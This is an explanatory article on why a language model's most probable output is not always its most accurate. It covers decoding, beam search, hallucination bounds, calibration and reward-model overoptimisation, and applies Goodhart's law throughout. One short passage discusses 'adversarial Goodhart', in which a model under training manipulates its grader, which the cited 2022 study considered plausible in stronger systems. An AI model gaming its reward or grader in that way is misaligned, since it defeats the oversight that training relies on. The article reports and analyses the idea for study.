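# Why a language model's most probable answer is not always its most accurate: Goodhart's law in decoding and preference tuning

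## Sequence probability, answer probability and Goodhart's law

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing so that its probabilities come to match what people write, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Neither the probability nor the rating measures truth, but both are often good proxies for it. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of France, the most probable answer is the correct one. On other questions, the most probable answer is only the most plausible, and a procedure that searches for it can miss a correct answer.

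Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem in general terms. Roughly, a statistic that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimize for the statistic. Whether this happens in a language model depends on how strongly one optimizes for probability and on which probability one uses, since a model provides more than one kind.

### From next-token probabilities to a text

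A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a prompt *x* and a continuation *y* of *T* tokens, the formula in the survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, is

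$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its sequence probability is 0.36. Each further token multiplies the total by at most one, so a long text has a tiny probability even when every token is likely.

Decoding is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into a text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it draws whole texts in proportion to their sequence probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature is a number τ by which the decoder divides the logits before it computes the probabilities. Setting τ to 1 gives plain sampling, lowering it towards 0 approaches greedy decoding, and raising it above 1 flattens the probabilities. At τ = 0.5, for example,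 two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at about 0.69 and 0.31.

The mode is the single most probable string under the model, and greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a string of probability 0.24, while the best string starting with B has probability 0.36. Finding the mode requires search. Best-of-N is a rough way to search: draw N complete outputs, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring. The score can be a grade from another model or the sequence probability itself. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) points out that when the score is the sequence probability, the output approaches the mode as N grows.

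The most probable sequence, or mode, may be unlike anything the model usually produces. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about 6 in 10³⁰. Any particular sequence with exactly fifty heads is about seven times less probable, but there are about 10²⁹ of them, and their combined probability is nearly 8%. Sampling will therefore often produce a sequence with fifty heads and almost never the mode.

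Two stages of training shape a model's probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a huge corpus. This produces a base model. A base model that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in that data, which is why Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, class pretraining as distribution estimation. Later, in preference tuning, people judge the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

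### Goodhart's law and its variants

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries began to use monetary targets to guide policy. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that some decline was to be expected after an oil shock, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, and it was based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

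Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is the number that people aim at. Writers on machine learning usually call that number the proxy and use "target" for what the proxy stands in for. Here, the proxy is a probability or a reward score, and the target is the correctness of the answer. Optimisation pressure is how hard a procedure pushes the proxy. Searching more widely, drawing more samples to choose from, and training for longer are examples of ways to increase it.

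*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the proxy. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for cases where the proxy overestimates the target. If we draw a hundred answers from a model and keep the one with the highest reward score, that answer is probably good, but the reward model probably also overrated it.

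In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation leaves the region in which the proxy and the target were correlated. Among the translations a model would normally produce, a more probable one may well be better. But Welleck and colleagues recount that when Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched for the most probable translation, the search often returned an empty string. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation scales up.

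Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training against that reward model then makes answers longer but no better, because padding adds words without information.

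Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For a language model, this would mean that the model being trained actively manipulates its grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models it studied in 2022, because they were too weak for such strategies. It considered it entirely plausible in later systems, and warned that the curves it measured might then no longer hold.

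The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional variant in the list, because it does not feel like what the original law was about and any definition that covers it must be very broad. The objection has some merit. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional case, cases with a high proxy value still have a higher expected goal value than the rest. The goal value tends to fall short of the proxy value, but choosing by the proxy is still better than choosing at random. A central bank is in a worse position when its chosen statistic no longer tracks inflation.

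### When the most probable answer is the right choice

Suppose a language model is asked what year a village church opened. The answer probability of a date is the total probability of all the strings that express it. Suppose three dates have answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and that each equals the chance that the date is correct. Always answering with the first date then gives an expected accuracy of 40%, the highest possible. Choosing randomly among the dates cannot improve on this, because the expected accuracy is a weighted average of the three dates' chances of being correct. For instance, sampling each date in proportion to its answer probability gives an expected accuracy of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%.

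Statisticians call the rule "take the most probable class" the Bayes optimal classifier, and Wagner and Abend cite the standard result that it minimises the error rate. In that sense, the most probable answer is the one to give. In this example, it is still wrong 60% of the time. Those errors come from missing information, so no way of choosing among the three dates would remove them.

The condition in the argument resembles calibration, which is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. If a calibrated model gives many answers a probability of 0.40, 40% of them are correct. But a model can appear calibrated when only its top answers are checked and still fail the condition. Suppose its top answers, at 0.40, are right 40% of the time, while its runners-up, at 0.35, are right 45% of the time. The runner-up would then be the better choice. Conversely,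 a badly overconfident model that gave the three dates probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would still lead to the correct choice, because the choice depends only on which date is most probable.

Wagner and Abend also argue that a model trained for accuracy should give its best date every time. It should therefore produce that date with a probability near 1, even though the date's chance of being right is still 0.40. They criticise a number of papers for treating the probability that a model produces an answer as the confidence that the answer deserves. On this view, we should expect studies to find that instruction training spoils calibration.

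### Where the choice can fail

The argument for choosing the most probable answer depends on three assumptions: that we are comparing answers, that each answer's probability equals its chance of being true, and that a good response only needs to be a correct guess. Any of these can fail even when the other two hold.

A decoder compares the probabilities of strings, but several strings can express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. "Puddle" can therefore have a higher probability than "Whirlpool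 bath" even when most of the probability goes to strings that express the right idea. The paper's other example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada", but when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it assigned the higher probability to "Canada".

The remedy in principle is to add up the probability of all strings with the same meaning. Wagner and Abend write the answer probability as

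$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\phi(y)=a} p(y \mid x),$$

where φ maps each string to the answer it expresses. The sum may be impossible to compute exactly, but there are cases in which it cannot change the outcome. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) observes that competition between wordings is harmless whenever the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the difference between the top two. With options at 0.55 and 0.30, only 0.15 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to rewordings of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach 0.45 and still lose.

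A deeper problem remains after adding up the wordings, because a base model's probabilities follow what people write. The proof that choosing the most probable class minimises error holds only for the distribution that produced the data, which here is a distribution of written text. Wagner and Abend cite work by Paik and others (2021) in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. They also imagine a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in the proportions of a survey of American adults, with 80% for round, 10% for flat and 10% unsure. Sampling from this model would produce a confident statement that Earth is flat about one time in ten. Always choosing the most probable answer would fix this, since the majority is right. But where the most common answer in the text is wrong, as with the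 bananas, it would turn a frequent error into a constant one. Preference tuning weakens the link to what people write but replaces it with a link to what raters like, which can also differ from the truth.

Even a model free of both faults can give a poor response by giving its best guess. The first date for the church is the best guess available, but a reader who takes it as fact will be misled more often than not. Whether it would be better to say "I don't know" depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A model can also give its guess and say that it is unsure. Wagner and Abend, borrowing from Yona and others (2024), compare the reply "March 22, 1958" to a question about a birth date with one that gives the same date and adds that the speaker is not sure. A score that counts only correct dates rates the two replies equally, although only the second conveys the speaker's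 uncertainty.

### Telling a poor proxy from a Goodhart failure

All three faults make probability an imperfect proxy for correctness, but every practical proxy is imperfect, and an imperfect one may still be the best guide available. A wrong answer from a high-probability string is therefore not enough to show Goodhart's law in action. If it were, the law would mean only that models make mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the failure as the point at which further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which suggests testing whether the rate of correct answers rises, stays flat or falls when the proxy is optimised harder and nothing else changes. A fall is a Goodhart failure in the full sense. If the rate stays flat, optimising the proxy further no longer helps, and if it rises, further optimisation is still useful, however many errors remain.

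The three dates show how one set of probabilities can both pass and fail this test. The answer probabilities are still 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, equal to the chances of being correct, but the wordings now differ. The first date comes in three formats, with sequence probabilities of 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. The second comes in two, at 0.18 and 0.17. The third comes in only one, perhaps because every page that gives it copied the same source. Its single sequence has a probability of 0.25, which makes it the mode even though the third date is the least likely to be correct.

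When best-of-N uses sequence probability as the score, accuracy falls steadily as N grows. A single draw is right 34.5% of the time, the better of two 31.4%, the best of four 28.3%, and the best of sixteen 25.1%, almost the same as the mode's 25%. Accuracy instead rises towards 40% as a procedure more sharply favours the date with the largest total probability. Both results come from the same model, which is perfectly calibrated over answers.

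Even when a proxy correlates with its target, raising the proxy may not improve the target. Zenn and Geiping measured sequence probability and correctness across eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, answers with higher probability were often more accurate. But when they changed a method's settings, which almost always raised the probability of the outputs, accuracy did not reliably rise. One possible reason is that easy questions tend to produce answers that are both highly probable and correct, and a decoder that raises the probability does not make the question easier.

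How much harm strong optimisation pressure does depends on the shape of the discrepancy between proxy and target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy, and finds that well-behaved errors produce only a very weak version. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong version is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim is a judgement about what real discrepancies look like, which the mathematics alone does not establish. The second is easier to accept, at least where nobody has characterised the discrepancy. Researchers can still raise the pressure in steps and measure accuracy at each step on questions with known answers.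 This finds the turning point for those questions, but it may lie elsewhere for others.

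## Why a trained model gives false statements high probability

Training text contains many errors, and a model that learns to match the text will reproduce some of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a base model would still generate plausible falsehoods, which the paper calls hallucinations, even if its training text contained only true statements. The rate of these falsehoods depends on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones.

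"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example from May 2025, in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays make a good test case because nothing else about a person predicts them.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues start with recognising true statements, which is easier than writing them. They call this task the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide all plausible strings into a set *V* of valid strings and a set *E* of errors. The task is to label each string in a test as valid or not. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, which contains only valid strings, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from *E*.

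A language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to label a string as valid if its probability under the model is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Let err<sub>iiv</sub> be the share of test items that this rule mislabels. Let err be the total probability that the model gives to errors, which is also how often plain sampling produces one. Then

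$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid strings, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. With birthdays in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio is below 0.3%. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

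The rule can go wrong in two ways, and both imply that the model generates errors. If the rule labels an error as valid, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the 1/(2|*E*|) probability that the test draws it. The rule can also label valid strings as invalid. Valid strings make up half of the test, so twice the rate of this mistake is the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model puts the same total probability below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid strings can account for very little of that probability, because there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

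For example, suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 people, and a model's training text happens to include 800 of those birthdays. The model gives each of the 800 a probability of 1 in 1,000. The training text has no information about the other 200 people, so the model spreads their share evenly over all the dates. Each date gets 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The rule therefore rejects the 200 true birthdays that the model never saw, which are 20% of the valid half and 10% of the whole test. By the bound, the model must generate errors at least 19.7% of the time, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

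No single false birthday has a high probability here, and the errors add up only because there are so many of them. But if a user asks about one of the 200 people by name, the model has to divide all of its probability among that person's possible birthdays, and the most probable one is almost certainly wrong. Because no date has more evidence than any other, the rate of correct answers is the same whether a decoder samples a date, picks the most probable one, or does something in between.

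### Why pretraining keeps δ small

If a model's δ is large, the bound may not require it to make any errors. For example, a model that only recited the 800 birthdays would never make an error, and its δ would be 0.2, which is enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

Pretraining pushes against this. The standard loss is the average of −log p̂(*x*) over text *x* from the training distribution, where p̂ is the model's probability. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that people do write, and it is infinite if the model rules such text out, as the reciting model does. To see what happens in less extreme cases, Kalai and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold by a factor *s* and then rescale everything so that it sums to one. At *s* = 1 nothing has changed yet, and the slope of the loss *L* at that point turns out to be δ, up to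 its sign:

$$\delta = \left|\,\frac{d}{ds}\,L(\hat p_s)\Big|_{s=1}\right| .$$

If the slope is not zero, training can still lower the loss by slightly changing *s*. For instance, if the model gave the 800 birthdays a total probability of 90% when they make up 80% of what people write, lowering *s* would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

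This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it without learning anything. The argument also concerns loss on fresh text from the same source. A model that makes many passes over a small corpus can keep lowering its loss on that corpus while δ grows.

### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the bound requires knowing how hard the Is-It-Valid problem is. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues work this out by counting the questions that the training text answers exactly once. They divide that count by the number *N* of training examples to get the singleton rate, *sr*. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

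The theorem holds even for a model that perfectly recalls every date in its training data, including those that appear only once. A high singleton rate matters because it indicates how much is missing from that data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose we remove one birthday mention from the corpus at random. With probability *sr*, it was the only mention of that person, and the rest of the corpus does not contain the answer. A new mention from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it concerns someone not in the corpus is also about *sr*. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

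The full theorem covers questions with one correct answer, drawn at random and independently for each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta ,$$

where *c* is a prompt and *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of wrong responses to it. The 2 is there because both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid. The third term allows for chance in which facts the corpus contains, and it shrinks slowly. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above *sr* when *N* is large, so nobody can improve the bound by much. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had made the same point about an earlier version without prompts,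 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The constructed model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does. If that is one time in ten, the model responds to a question about an unfamiliar name by giving "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. Sampling then produces a wrong date nine times out of ten. The most probable string is "I don't know", which is a valid response and so better than a typical sample here. Greedy decoding may still miss it. If the model writes dates digit by digit with the day first, nearly a third of all dates begin with "1", so that digit is more probable than the first word of "I don't know".

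Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts in a fixed format (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). As they raised the share of facts seen exactly once from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

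Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformer models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration. For T5-Small, with 28% of the facts seen once, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. They think the repetition moves probability towards statements the model has learned well and away from the uncertain tail, where truths and falsehoods look alike. In two GPT-2 models, though, repetition late in training increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

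These results support the theorem's proposed mechanism, at least for small models and artificial facts. They are not a fully independent check, because the initials and affiliations the journal lists for the two reviewers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

### What the theorem assumes, and what critics say

The theorem assumes error-free training data, a finite set of plausible strings, and prompts that come from the same distribution as the training text. The seen-once bound also assumes that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues argue that real conditions are worse, so error rates should be higher. They present the result as a limit on base models and reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, although it would be badly calibrated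 as a model of text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. Working in the 2023 framework, they find that hallucination depends on whether the model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it does innovate, it will hallucinate with high probability. More data does not help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. They also point out that the framework defines truth only by the source of the text, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

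Their result relies on an assumption from the 2023 paper that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption for science, because existing data make some untested claims much more plausible than others. They note that under the original assumptions, a model could essentially never discover anything. They add a frontier of candidate statements that the data neither establish nor rule out. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that writes about the frontier produces, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. They also fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries. The birthday result still holds,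 because no pattern connects one person's birthday with another's, but a high singleton rate is a bad sign only for facts that lack a pattern.

The work does not establish how many real errors involve such facts. Vempala, in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes it as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of". If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly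 counted one.

The forum post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, which comments only on the paper's abstract and introduction, doubts that purely random facts are the main cause. It suggests two other causes: text that mentions a birthday nearly always continues with a date, and graders in later training can mistake a false date for a true one. The post also reports newer models' answers to the birthday question. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they did not know. DeepSeek's default chat model invented a date three times in a row, but admitted ignorance when the prompt explicitly offered that option. One question about one person is weak evidence, but the results fit the view that a base model can only guess because it lacks the fact, and that later training and the prompt determine whether the user sees a guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination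 that survives later training to benchmarks that reward guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that they name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate the two empirically.

Search engines can supply some of the missing facts, but a search can fail, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that a model can misinterpret what it retrieves. A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure, but it then withholds some correct answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard 52% of its correct ones.

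### Falsehoods that people repeat

A model can get a birthday wrong because the training text doesn't include it. For popular misconceptions, as for the colour of bananas, the wrong answer appears in the text more often than the right one, so a model that fits the text more closely gets these questions wrong more often.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks of the time. One would expect this if the models had learned the false answers by imitating their training text, since larger models imitate that text more closely.

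The 58% comes from questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote to make models give false answers. They kept many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions. Most of the models were also base models, trained to continue text from the web. Kalai and colleagues, who classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out", write that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That is plausible, because an informed grader can spot and correct a misconception but would have to look up an obscure birthday.

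### The pull of familiar wording

A model can also give a wrong answer when the question contains everything needed to answer it. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and decoding it means counting back the same number of places. This rule completely determines the answer, so whether the answer is a common sentence or gibberish shouldn't affect accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that it would affect language models' accuracy, because models learn to predict likely text before they learn anything else. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13% when they were unlikely ones.

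The same thing happened with other simple tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. In one example, it counted 29 letters as 30, a number that occurs much more often in text. The probability of the question mattered less than that of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, it was correct 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

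Familiar tasks have a similar advantage over rare ones. Online forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

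One way to understand these errors is that the model combines uncertain evidence with how likely people are to write each answer. Suppose the coded text fits the correct answer, a rare string, 20 times better than it fits a common phrase. If the common phrase was 100 times more probable before the coded text was considered, it is still five times more probable afterward. This reasoning is sensible for someone reading smudged handwriting, since most messages are ordinary. It would even raise a poor decoder's accuracy on the messages people usually send. It fails on unusual messages, where the output is a fluent sentence with no sign of the error.

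If so, better decoding should weaken the effect, because stronger evidence reduces the influence of the expectation. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 work through the cipher one letter at a time. They used seven-letter words that all split into two tokens, so that differences in tokenisation could not explain the results. The words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero at most shift levels without the steps and averaged 32% with them, but accuracy with the steps still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure, but not reliably when the output was a word. Accuracy also fell as the shift required more counting, and jumped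 at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning, but noisily, with help from memory and from the probability of the answer. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

OpenAI had trained o1 specifically to reason in steps, so it was the obvious next test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reran several of the tasks on o1-preview. The model decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable ones. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but they are still 45 percentage points apart. o1-preview also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

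o1 had much less trouble with rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the first letter, though using the second letter took far more tokens. In sorting, reverse alphabetical order, the rarer request, was harder than alphabetical order only when McCoy and colleagues made the task more difficult by using words that all started with the same letter.

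McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias towards likely answers. Each step of the reasoning is also generated text and leans towards likely wording. And if the model in effect weighs several lines of reasoning against each other, it may favour the one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. The percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are much stronger. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues suggest the simple remedy of letting the model run a program. A few lines of Python shift letters equally well whether or not the result is a likely sentence.

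## What happens when a decoder finds the most probable text

Greedy decoding can miss the mode, or most probable string, so for years developers of machine translation systems searched more widely. Widening the search improved translations up to a point, then made them worse. When two researchers found the true modes of a translation model, about half of them contained no words.

### Beam search and exact search on five words

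A tiny hypothetical model translates the French sentence "Il pleut" ("it is raining") using a vocabulary of five words and a stop token that ends the text. The first token is "it" with probability 0.40, "rain" with probability 0.35, or the stop token with probability 0.25. After "it" comes "rains" (0.5), "pours" (0.3) or "falls" (0.2). After "rain" comes "falls" (0.6) or "pours" (0.4). The model always stops after two words, so it has six possible outputs.

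| Output | Calculation | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| rain falls | 0.35 × 0.6 | 0.21 |
| it rains | 0.40 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| rain pours | 0.35 × 0.4 | 0.14 |
| it pours | 0.40 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| it falls | 0.40 × 0.2 | 0.08 |

Greedy decoding starts with "it", continues with "rains" and ends up with a probability of 0.20.

Beam search keeps several strings at once, and the number it keeps is the beam size. At each step it extends every unfinished string by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a beam size of 2, the first step keeps "it" and "rain" and drops the empty string, which ranks third. The second step keeps "rain falls" and "it rains", and the search returns "rain falls", which is more probable than the greedy output. With a beam size of 3, the first step also keeps the empty string. That string is already finished, so its probability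 stays at 0.25 while the others become less probable with each added word. After the second step the empty string ranks first, and the search returns it.

Exact search is guaranteed to find the mode. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) showed how to do this without examining every string. Adding a token can only lower a string's probability, so the search can abandon a partial string as soon as it falls below the best complete string found so far. In the example, the search might begin with beam search's "rain falls" at 0.21. Stopping immediately gives the empty string at 0.25, which becomes the new best. The partial string "It" has probability 0.40 and could still lead to something better, but none of its continuations exceeds 0.20. The continuations of "rain" reach 0.21 at most, so the empty string is the mode. Real models need such shortcuts because, with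 a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Wider beams and worse translations

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size for eight language pairs. In older statistical systems, wider beams had typically improved translations, with diminishing returns. In the neural systems, translations improved up to a certain beam size and then, in almost all cases, got worse. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality declined mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Normalising each string's score by its length raised the best beam size to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell after that. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named this problem the "beam search curse".

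Translation quality can fall steeply as the beam widens. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tested a Russian-to-English system using BLEU, a common measure that scores a translation out of 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the score by more than 20 points. At 1,000, the outputs had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% were empty.

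Even a very wide beam can miss the mode, so these experiments did not show what a perfect search would find. Stahlberg and Byrne answered that question for 2,169 sentences translated from English to German. They count a search error when the decoder fails to find the mode for a sentence.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
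| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

This clearly meets the test for a Goodhart failure, with translation quality as the target. Moderate optimization of sequence probability raised quality by a point, but full optimization destroyed it. Long sentences fared worst, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", a conclusion they found highly unsatisfactory.

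### Repetition, and ratings that rise and then fall

A model has much more freedom when it continues a story than when it translates, because a translation has to follow its source. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue thousands of web pages. When they gave it a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

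Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This was true of 73.7% of greedy outputs and 28.9% of beam search outputs with a beam size of 16, but only 0.28% of human-written passages. Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again. The model gave the typical token in the beam search outputs a probability of about 68%, compared with about 8% in human-written text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing keeps moving to less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious.

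Plain sampling avoided the loops but often produced incoherent text. At each step, thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small probability, but their combined probability is large enough that sampling sometimes picks one. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. The resulting text was close to human writing in both repetition rate and predictability.

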